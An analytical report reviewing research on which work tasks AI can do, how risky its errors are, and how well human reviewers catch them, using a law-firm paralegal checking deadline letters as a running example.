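Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings of human involvement for single tasks. They selected O*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least monthly, and had workers rate the ones they had done themselves. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated 844 tasks in 104 occupations. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, with at least two experts per task. Both groups used what the researchers call the Human Agency Scale:

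| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | Gives a little input so that AI does its best work |
| H3 | Works with AI as an equal, and the two do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Gives input that AI needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Stays involved throughout, because AI can't function otherwise |

Shao and colleagues compared workers' most common answer for each task with experts'. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5 percent, and experts chose a higher level for about a quarter. The researchers conclude that workers generally prefer more human involvement than experts consider technically necessary.

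That conclusion depends on how one reads the workers' answers. Shao and colleagues call them the "desired" level, but they asked workers how much collaboration the task would *need* for the worker and AI to complete it effectively. A paralegal who wants to hand over a task might still choose H4 because she expects AI to get it wrong without her. Some of the gap may therefore come from different beliefs about what AI can do.

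The survey also measured workers' preferences more directly, by asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to do each task for them completely. The average was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. Court clerks gave 4.33 to telling people when they have to appear in court, one of the twenty highest ratings, while librarians gave 1.67 to classifying and cataloguing books, one of the twenty lowest. If an employer kept people involved only where they wanted to be, they would check the cataloguing but not the court dates, even though a wrong court date can make someone miss a hearing and a book in the wrong category is mostly a nuisance.

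People have good reasons besides risk to want to keep a task. In the same survey, workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks and found that the tasks most likely to be exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. These findings are a reason to consult workers before automating such tasks, but they have little to do with whether someone should check the output.

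Workers in the same occupation also differ in how much they want tasks automated. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for only 5 percent of the remaining variation in desire for automation (an intraclass correlation of 0.05). The survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of eight ratings has a reliability of about 0.30, and reaching 0.80 would take 76 workers per task.

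The researchers describe the 5 percent as a real signal and report that the ICC rises to 0.41 in a subset of 238 tasks. But they selected those tasks for agreement among workers and for averages far from the overall mean, which almost guaranteed a higher ICC.

Experts agreed only moderately on how much human involvement each task requires, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

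### Wanted, feasible and necessary

The survey results are easier to use if one keeps apart three questions about human involvement. The letter that gives a client her last day to sue has a different answer to each:

| Question | Best evidence | Deadline letter |
|---|---|---|
| How much involvement do people want? | Answers from those who do the work | The paralegal may be glad to hand it over |
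| How little involvement is feasible? | Tests of AI on the task | AI may be able to write and send it alone |
| How much involvement is necessary to keep the risk acceptable? | Error rates, losses and how many errors a reviewer catches | Someone should check the date before it goes out |

The Human Agency Scale rates the level of human involvement that is wanted in a task and the level that is feasible. An expert who chooses H1 believes that AI can complete the task by itself, but the rating doesn't cover whether anyone should check the result. A higher level doesn't guarantee a check either. If a paralegal interviews a client and AI turns her notes into a letter, her input is essential, but she may never see the letter.

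The scale's H5 level also seems to identify work such as advising and persuading people more than work where a mistake does the most damage. Workers and experts rated each task on four characteristics, one of which combined uncertainty with high-stakes decisions. The tasks at H5 stood out mainly for interpersonal communication and, in the experts' ratings, for specialised knowledge.

Workers in the survey who chose H3 or above could tick reasons, including that the task "needs validation or oversight to ensure quality." The share of workers who ticked this reason for a given task would give a firm a better starting point for planning review than the level they chose, though it would still reflect opinion, and many of them had used AI very little for that task.

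Ratings of what AI can do also go out of date quickly. Ranjit and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 exposure study that AI could fully automate only about 1.86 percent of tasks without human oversight. That share must have grown since, but the harm caused by an error such as a wrong court date has not changed.

### Scoring capability and risk together

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) rated risk separately from capability. They had four language models score each of O*NET's 2,087 Detailed Work Activities (DWAs) on two scales.

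The capability scale runs from 0 to 3. An activity gets 3 if a language model can do it alone, 2 if the model needs tools such as web search, 1 if an IT department would first have to connect the model to other systems, and 0 if a person must take part. The risk scale runs from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a typo that anyone can fix, 3 means the loss of a client, 4 means a lawsuit or a major safety incident, and 5 means danger to life, the loss of a licence or bankruptcy.

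A fixed rule then turns each pair of scores into an automation score:

| Capability | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and Huang first define the score as the probability that an activity will lose all human involvement within one to three years, but later call it an index of relative vulnerability. The second reading is safer because they set the numbers in the table by hand. They hope others will replace those numbers with figures based on insurance and legal settlement data.

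In the column for risk 4, the score can't exceed 0.3 however capable the AI is, which comes close to a rule for human review. Gao and Huang explain that in such work the person becomes the reviewer and bears the main liability. Their examples are drafting binding contracts and completing financial audits.

A manager couldn't use the combined score this way, though, because the same number can have different causes. An activity also gets 0.3 if it is harmless but needs some work from the IT department. A zero can mean that AI can't do the activity or that a mistake would be too dangerous. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score exactly zero as occupations, although a good dishwashing robot would need little supervision and a surgical robot would need a great deal.

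The capability scale adds to the confusion because its scores already partly reflect the need for a person. The instructions to the models reserve level 0 for physical work, delicate emotional support, and "critical moral and legal final decisions." The last category is partly a judgement about who *should* decide. A manager would do better to look directly at the risk scores, which are in the data Gao and Huang share.

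Even the risk scores have a basic problem, because the models rated activities without knowing the occupation. Gao and Huang deliberately left out that context, so "Prepare legal documents" gets one risk score for both binding settlements and the upkeep of a judge's law library.

### The weakest step

Gao and Huang's way of combining activities into tasks is more useful for oversight. Suppose a task consists of five activities with automation scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.8, which makes the task look mostly safe to automate. Gao and Huang instead give the task the lowest of the five scores, 0, because they argue that one critical failure can destroy the value of the whole process. A firm that screens its own tasks for risk should likewise rate each task by its riskiest step, since the harmless steps don't make the dangerous one safer.

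Rating a task by the lowest score among its linked detailed work activities (DWAs) rarely makes a difference in O*NET, because task statements have an average of only 1.3 links to DWAs. If every statement has at least one link, at least 72 percent have exactly one, so there is only one score to use. The rule would work better with a firm's own list of steps, where checking the citations in a brief is listed separately.

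The effect is also weaker at the occupation level. Gao and Huang score an occupation by averaging its task scores, weighted by importance, so safer tasks can offset one that scores zero.

### How the experts compared

To test the models' ratings, Gao and Huang had 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. Eleven worked in technology and 20 in fields such as law, ethics and management. The experts agreed with the models much more about what AI can do than about how bad a mistake would be. For capability, the paper reports a rank correlation between experts and models of 0.876 in one passage and 0.828 in another. For risk, the correlation was 0.57 for the technology experts and 0.53 for the others.

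The average risk ratings depended on how far the four models agreed with one another:

| Models' risk ratings | Activities | Models | Technology experts | Risk and management experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| One model a point away | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| More disagreement | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

Gao and Huang emphasise the bottom row, where the risk and management experts rated risk 0.35 points higher than the models did. They attribute this to accountability, since managers can face legal consequences and language models can't. That may be right, but in the top row these experts rated risk lower than the models did. Over all 100 activities, the averages are nearly equal, at 3.28 for the models and 3.35 for these experts. The experts' averages varied less from row to row, as they would if the experts used the middle of the scale more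 often.

For the other 1,987 activities, the scores come from the models alone. All four models date from 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gao and Huang chose models they could run on their own hardware so that others could repeat the ratings without depending on a service that a company could change. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

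Small disagreements between these models can change the automation score a lot, because Gao and Huang round the average rating to a whole number. Suppose an activity has a capability of 3, and the models rate its risk at 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3.25, which rounds to 3, and the automation score is 0.7. If one of the other three models also gave it a 4, the average would be 3.5, which rounds to 4, and the score would drop to 0.3.

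Gao and Huang also recalculated their results under a looser and a stricter version of the rule. The order of occupations hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher, which is reassuring for economists who compare occupations. But an activity with a capability of 3 and a risk of 4 scores 0.7 under the looser rule and 0 under the stricter one. A firm would most want a clear answer about such activities, because AI can do the work and a mistake could end in court.

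### Describing what could go wrong

A reviewer cannot tell from a risk score which mistakes to look for. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to describe those mistakes. They had the language model GPT-4o mini write up to five risk scenarios for each of 2,078 O*NET tasks, producing 8,356 in total, or about four per task. The model also labelled each scenario by severity, from minimal to critical, and by whether AI was replacing or assisting a worker.

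The largest category was erroneous actions, such as misreading data or recommending the wrong thing, which made up 30.6 percent of scenarios. In more than two thirds of these, AI was assisting a worker who then acted on the mistake. The next largest was the erosion of people's abilities, at 21.3 percent, and AI was assisting a worker in 97 percent of those scenarios. Most described workers who gradually stop questioning or checking what the AI produces. Scenarios in which AI replaced the worker more often involved harm to the organisation, such as financial losses and disrupted operations.

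La Malfa and colleagues conclude that assisted work is not inherently safe. A firm therefore has not dealt with the risk just by classing a task as augmentation. A paralegal who has stopped reading AI drafts closely is still fully responsible for them, but she will catch fewer errors than the firm expects.

The scenarios illustrate this problem well but can't show how common it is at work. La Malfa and colleagues say their percentages describe only the collection of scenarios. The percentages also depend on the prompt, which included a framework of possible risks. That framework mentions over-reliance on AI, so it isn't surprising that the model often wrote about it.

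The collection also seems to miss some risks. Only 57 scenarios, or 0.7 percent, involve AI making something up, although invented court decisions are among the best-known AI failures in legal work. When the researchers added 233 real incidents and documented failures, they had to create a category for geopolitical and security risks because none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into it.

La Malfa and colleagues may have used a task set that Ranjit and colleagues describe, since the numbers of tasks and occupations match. That set keeps at most ten tasks per occupation and favours tasks that people do often and that AI is likely to affect. It would therefore tend to leave out rare tasks, including some where a mistake does the most damage.

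### Why plausible scenarios are not enough

La Malfa and colleagues had 45 workers from ten occupations check the scenarios. They drew ten scenarios at random for each occupation, and each worker rated the ten for their own. The 450 ratings covered only about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2 percent of the total. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for how well the scenario fitted the task.

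A second language model rated all 8,356 scenarios for plausibility, with an average of 4.81. A third model rated 370 of them again and agreed on whether the scenario was plausible, implausible or in between in 98.9 percent of cases. This agreement is weak evidence that the models can tell plausible scenarios from implausible ones. The average is so close to the maximum that nearly every scenario must count as plausible, and two models that rated every scenario plausible would agree just as often.

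The larger difficulty is that a plausible risk scenario exists for almost any task. AI could put the wrong address in a letter confirming a meeting, and the client could miss the meeting and take her business elsewhere. A paralegal would probably call this plausible, as she would a letter with the wrong deadline for suing. The model had to write risks for every task it received, so it could not label a task fairly safe.

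Workers also rated the scenarios on ten qualities, including usefulness, detail and originality. These did not include whether the severity label was right or whether a person should check the AI's work. A stronger test would have people who know the job judge which of two tasks could do more damage, across many pairs, then check whether the severity labels rank the tasks in the same order. Comparing the labels with records of real mistakes would be better still.

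The scenarios can help a firm that has already decided to review a task. A paralegal and a lawyer could read the four or so scenarios for drafting legal documents and discuss whether their current check would catch each mistake. If one scenario has AI relying on an outdated version of a contract, and nobody in the office compares versions, they could add that comparison to the check.

### The indices proposed for O*NET

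O*NET may soon have official AI ratings of its own. In their review of 18 June 2026, Putka and colleagues propose 16 indices for O*NET to consider:

| Indices | What they would rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge and skills that an occupation requires, and which skills are related to AI |
| 5–8 | Whether AI can automate or augment an occupation's tasks, both one at a time and as a whole |
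| 9–12 | The same for behaviour that supports colleagues and the organisation |
| 13–16 | The same for the whole job, based on O*NET's descriptions or on job advertisements |

All 16 were still proposals at that date, and Putka and colleagues expect that fewer may survive development and testing.

Several language models would each generate ratings from the same prompt more than once, and O*NET would average the results. Disagreement between the models could show users how uncertain a rating is, and regular updates could show how the rating changes over time. This would clearly improve on the 2023 labels.

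Index 5 would come closest to the question of human review. It would rate whether current AI can automate a task, which the review defines as AI acting without human approval. A high rating would mean only that AI is able to do the task without approval, though a hurried manager might take it to mean that approval is unnecessary. For example, AI might well be able to find a date in a case file, write the deadline letter and send it. The letter would then deserve a high rating for automation, but someone should still check the date.

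The models might not even use the same criteria. One could give the letter a low rating because a mistake would be serious, while another could rate only whether AI can write and send it. Clearer instructions could settle which criteria to use, but neither choice would solve the manager's problem. A rating that excludes the stakes measures only capability. When the stakes are included, a low rating could mean either that AI can't do the task or that it shouldn't, as with Gao and Huang's zeros.

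Index 6 would rate whether AI can augment a person's work on the task. The review's definition of augmented work already assumes that people remain fully responsible for decisions, so the models would not assess that responsibility. A high rating would mean that AI can help a paralegal a lot, but would not show whether she can still spot its mistakes.

The planned tests wouldn't reveal these problems. Putka and colleagues recommend checking whether the models' ratings agree, and whether the new ratings correlate with similar indices and with expert judgements. A high correlation with earlier automation scores would be good evidence that Index 5 measures what AI can do. O*NET would have to compare the index with records of errors and their consequences to find out whether it identifies tasks that need approval.

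Putka and colleagues set out to measure AI's effect on work, not to plan oversight of AI. They say they did not develop a framework for using the indices in decisions, and that doing so would take more thought.

O*NET could come closer to rating the need for review by asking incumbents to rate the consequence of error for every task, as they already do for importance and frequency, instead of once for the whole job. This would add about twenty answers for an occupation with twenty tasks, which is a real burden when fewer and fewer people return the questionnaire. O*NET could start with the experts it recruits through professional associations, or with core tasks only, although a rare task with serious consequences may well be supplemental.

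Workers might still exaggerate the consequences of their mistakes, and the task of preparing correspondence would still have one rating for both kinds of letter. But a law firm could see whether paralegals consider a mistake in a pleading worse than one in a set of exhibits, which O*NET's current ratings can't show.

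## What deployed systems show about errors and human review

Even if O*NET asked workers how serious a mistake in each task would be, their answers would still be opinions. Companies that run AI systems have records of what people asked for, what the AI did and when somebody stepped in. These records might show how often AI fails at a task and how well people catch the failures, information that no inventory contains.

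### Success rates for O*NET tasks

For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took one week in November 2025 and sampled a million conversations with its Claude chatbot and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A Claude model matched each record to an O*NET task and answered questions about it, including whether Claude had completed the task and how much decision-making the user had left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the answers for each task gives its success rate and autonomy score.

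A task can be automated without giving Claude much autonomy. When a user asks for a paragraph in French, Claude does the whole task, so the request counts as automated, but it gets a low autonomy score because Claude has little to decide.

| Records | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| All chatbot conversations | 67% |
| Chatbot, managing personal life | 78% |
| Chatbot, software development | 61% |
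| All API records | 49% |
| API, tasks that take a person under an hour | about 60% |
| API, tasks that take a person five hours or more | about 45% |

The chatbot's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, but much more slowly than the API's. Anthropic suggests this may be because users break long tasks into steps and correct Claude as they go. If so, part of the 67 percent is a result of human review. The comparison with the API is rough because each API record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

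Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. If paralegals have learned not to ask it about a certain court's rules, the failures they avoid don't appear in the data. The figures are more than a year old, and newer models fail less often at the same work.

Success depends on the user as well as the task. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when both groups were compared on the same narrowly defined tasks. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

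The amount of autonomy varies even when the output is the same. Anthropic (June 2026) found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its tool for programming and other computer work, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A task inventory would list both posts as the same task, although the writer using the chat or office product had a dozen chances to notice a mistake before the post was finished, while the Claude Code user had only the finished text to check.

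### What a transcript leaves out

When a model judges success from a transcript, its rating can't reflect what happened after the conversation. If a paralegal asks Claude for cases that support an argument, thanks it and closes the window, the conversation looks like a success even if one of the cases doesn't exist. Microsoft's completion rate, which Tomlinson and colleagues used in their exposure score, has the same weakness.

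Anthropic compared the judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback, and used internal and artificial data for the API. It describes the measures as directionally accurate, not exact. That is good enough to show that long tasks fail more often than short ones, but the level could be far off. If the model recognised 95 percent of real successes and also passed 40 percent of failures, a true success rate of 49 percent would appear as 67 percent:

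0.49 × 0.95 + 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.67

A firm also cannot calculate the chance of a harmful error by subtracting the success rate from 100%. Many failures are obvious and do little harm, as when Claude misunderstands the request and the user gives up. Harmful errors are more likely to be in work that appears to have succeeded.

A stricter definition of success changes the results considerably. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counted a session as a verified success only if a model judged it successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

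| User's expertise in the task | At least partial success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 77% | 15% |
| Intermediate or higher | 91–92% | 28–33% |

So the same sessions support a success rate of about 90 percent or about 30 percent, depending on the measure. Most of the difference consists of partial successes and sessions whose transcripts don't show whether the task succeeded, rather than proven failures. Even the strict measure can count errors as successes, since a user who overlooks a mistake may well confirm that everything is fine.

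Programmers have tests they can run in seconds. The only comparable check for a legal brief is looking up whether the cited cases exist, so paralegals in a similar study would probably leave even more of the work unverified.

### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off, and they do so more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

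Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder work, which needs more correction from any user.

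The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Only 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, these users corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3 percent of turns. Nobody knows how many of the other turns contained a mistake, so the 3 percent could reflect careful review of a reliable system or cursory review of an unreliable one.

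Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions that agents took through the API. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review the results later, which Anthropic can't observe.

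People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex ones. The drop is understandable, since approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds, but it means that people were least involved in the tasks with the most steps to follow.

Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring for a single action, but less so for a whole job. If an agent took 40 actions and each had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be

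1 − 0.992⁴⁰ = 0.27

In reality, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many jobs would have none and some would have several. An agent that writes and sends letters for a law firm would take several. Some of the other actions, such as entering a wrong deadline in a calendar, can be undone only for a while.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the worry that people will approve actions without checking them is reasonable. Anthropic's study can't show that monitoring works better than approving every action, because it didn't measure how many harmful errors got through under either. Nearly half of the API actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result. Anthropic notes that checking an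 agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

### When there is too much to read

At Anthropic, AI agents produce more than employees can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week, and checking it against the sources would take longer. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

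Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. A company under pressure to remove such delays will be tempted to remove the approvals that cause them.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Anthropic deleted or reverted code written by agents at the same rate as code written by people. This is better evidence of quality than a judgement from a transcript, because it reflects what happened to the code after the session ended. But it counts only problems that somebody noticed, and engineers may have given agents the easier work.

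At an equal error rate, more output also means more errors. According to the same summary, each engineer was submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. If an engineer used to make 20 changes a month and one had to be undone, she would now make 102, and someone would have to find about five that need undoing.

### Work graded by professionals

Showing AI output to people who do the job may be the most direct way to learn how good it is. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers but not paralegals, from nine large sectors of the American economy. The researchers used O*NET task lists to find occupations with mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then built 1,320 tasks from real work products, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan.

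Professionals compared an AI system's deliverable with one by a human expert in their own occupation, without knowing which was which. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

These tasks are much more specific than O*NET's statements, since each comes with its source files and a clear request. This makes the grading more meaningful, but it leaves out part of the job. A lawyer often has to work out what the client needs and which documents are missing before anyone can write a brief.

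The score measures how often professionals preferred the AI's work or found it equally good, not how often it was safe to use. A model could gain several points through clearer writing and still invent a case just as often. A narrow loss over formatting also counts the same as a loss over advice that could ruin a client.

The researchers therefore had experts grade how serious GPT-5's failures were, counting as failures the deliverables that lost to a human's. The experts rated roughly 3 percent of these failures catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up about 2 percent of all its deliverables. GPT-5 is an old model, and the figure for a current one could be quite different.

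A rate like this is closer to what a firm needs than an average score, but it is hard to estimate for a single occupation. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. If 2 percent of a model's legal deliverables were catastrophic, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of five would be about 10 percent. The full set has about 30 tasks per occupation, which raises the chance to 45 percent. A model that makes a catastrophic error in one of every 50 legal documents could therefore complete all 30 legal tasks without making one.

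### How well reviewers catch mistakes

A high error rate matters less if reviewers catch the errors, but people sometimes accept a machine's wrong output in place of their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2012 review of research on this bias, mostly in medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled several experiments and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If clinicians working alone were wrong in 20 percent of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25 percent.

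Later experiments with AI have found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 percent. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

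Training people to use AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model, but for one group the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group. The trial was small, and it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

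*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Adding a person to an AI that was already better often didn't help. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone were better than the AI.

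This exposes a gap in the formula for when a check pays for itself, which assumes that a reviewer can only remove errors. Reviewers also change correct output to something wrong. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer spoils, and a spoiled output does as much damage as an AI error, review pays when

[*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *L* > *c*

For the deadline letter, *p* was 5 percent, *d* 60 percent and *L* $20,000. If the paralegal introduces errors into 1 percent of correct letters, the benefit of a review falls from $600 to $410, well above the $3 it costs. But if a better model got only 1 percent of deadlines wrong, she would add more errors than she removed, and the firm would be better off without her review.

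The firm can prevent this by letting her alter a date only after she finds the correct one in the case file. That should keep *f* close to zero, and the check remains worthwhile at very low error rates. The rule would probably also raise *d*, because she has to look up the date herself instead of deciding whether the AI's version looks right.

Expertise also helps when a session runs into trouble. In troubled Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that experts still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison accounts for the type and value of the work, but a model inferred expertise partly from whether users corrected Claude, so the expertise measure already includes some of the skill it is meant to explain.

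Review may also become harder to staff over time. Some of Anthropic's employees worry that they are losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 users, people who delegated more reported learning at the same rate as others. But self-reports may miss fading skills, because few people would notice that they had stopped spotting a certain kind of mistake.

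### Whether exposed tasks need less checking

The available evidence is indirect, but it mostly suggests that highly exposed tasks do not have fewer harmful errors. If they did, a manager could use exposure as a rough guide to where people can stop checking.

In the *Economic primitives* data, Anthropic estimated that Claude made chatbot tasks 9 times faster when the request took a high school education to understand, and 12 times faster when it took a college degree. The success rate fell from 70 percent for requests below high school level to 66 percent at college level. Four points is a small difference for such an imprecise measure, so the safest reading is that AI isn't noticeably more reliable on tasks where it saves more time.

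GDPval leads to a similar conclusion. Nearly all of its tasks are the kind of computer work that exposure indices rate highly, yet professionals preferred the human's version in more than half of the original comparisons. Because GDPval has no physical tasks for comparison, it can't show whether error rates rise or fall with exposure.

Anthropic also combined success with exposure in a measure it calls effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. The measure weights each task's success rate by the time workers spend on it. Radiologists rank higher on this measure than on a simple count of tasks, because Claude was often judged successful at interpreting images and preparing reports, which take up much of their day. A missed tumour in these tasks can be fatal. The measure is an improvement for economists, but high coverage would be a bad reason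 to stop checking Claude's work.

Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory draws the opposite lesson in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), arguing that human oversight is more valuable on the most complex tasks because Claude struggles most with them. This holds only if people can still recognise the mistakes. Suppose AI makes harmful errors in 30 percent of simple tasks and 34 percent of complex ones, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in simple tasks but only 50 percent in complex ones. Review then prevents an error in 18 percent of simple tasks and 17 percent of complex ones, so reviewing complex work would be slightly less useful despite its higher error rate, unless the errors there do more harm.

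The cost of an error seems to vary much more than its frequency. In the chatbot data, the failure rate was 22 percent for managing personal life and 39 percent for software development, less than a twofold difference. The losses from a wrong meeting letter and a wrong deadline letter differ by a factor of 400. Even perfectly accurate success rates for every O*NET task would therefore leave out most of what separates work that needs a check from work that doesn't.

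None of these studies measured exposure, error severity and reviewers' performance together on the same tasks. The usage logs show exposure and a rough success rate but don't record outcomes. GDPval covers severity, but no reviewers corrected the work. The automation bias experiments tested reviewers, but only on a few narrow tasks, mostly in medicine. Combining the results would mean assuming that reviewers behave alike in different jobs, such as a paralegal checking a brief and a radiologist reading a mammogram.

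A firm can measure its own reviewers more directly by planting errors. It could put a wrong date or an overturned case into some AI drafts, have paralegals review them as usual, and remove any planted errors they miss before the drafts leave the office. If the paralegals catch 7 of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 35 to 93 percent. If they catch 70 of 100, it narrows to about 60 to 79 percent. Ten planted errors are enough to reveal a check that catches almost nothing, but a firm would need many more to show that a check is good enough for letters about deadlines.
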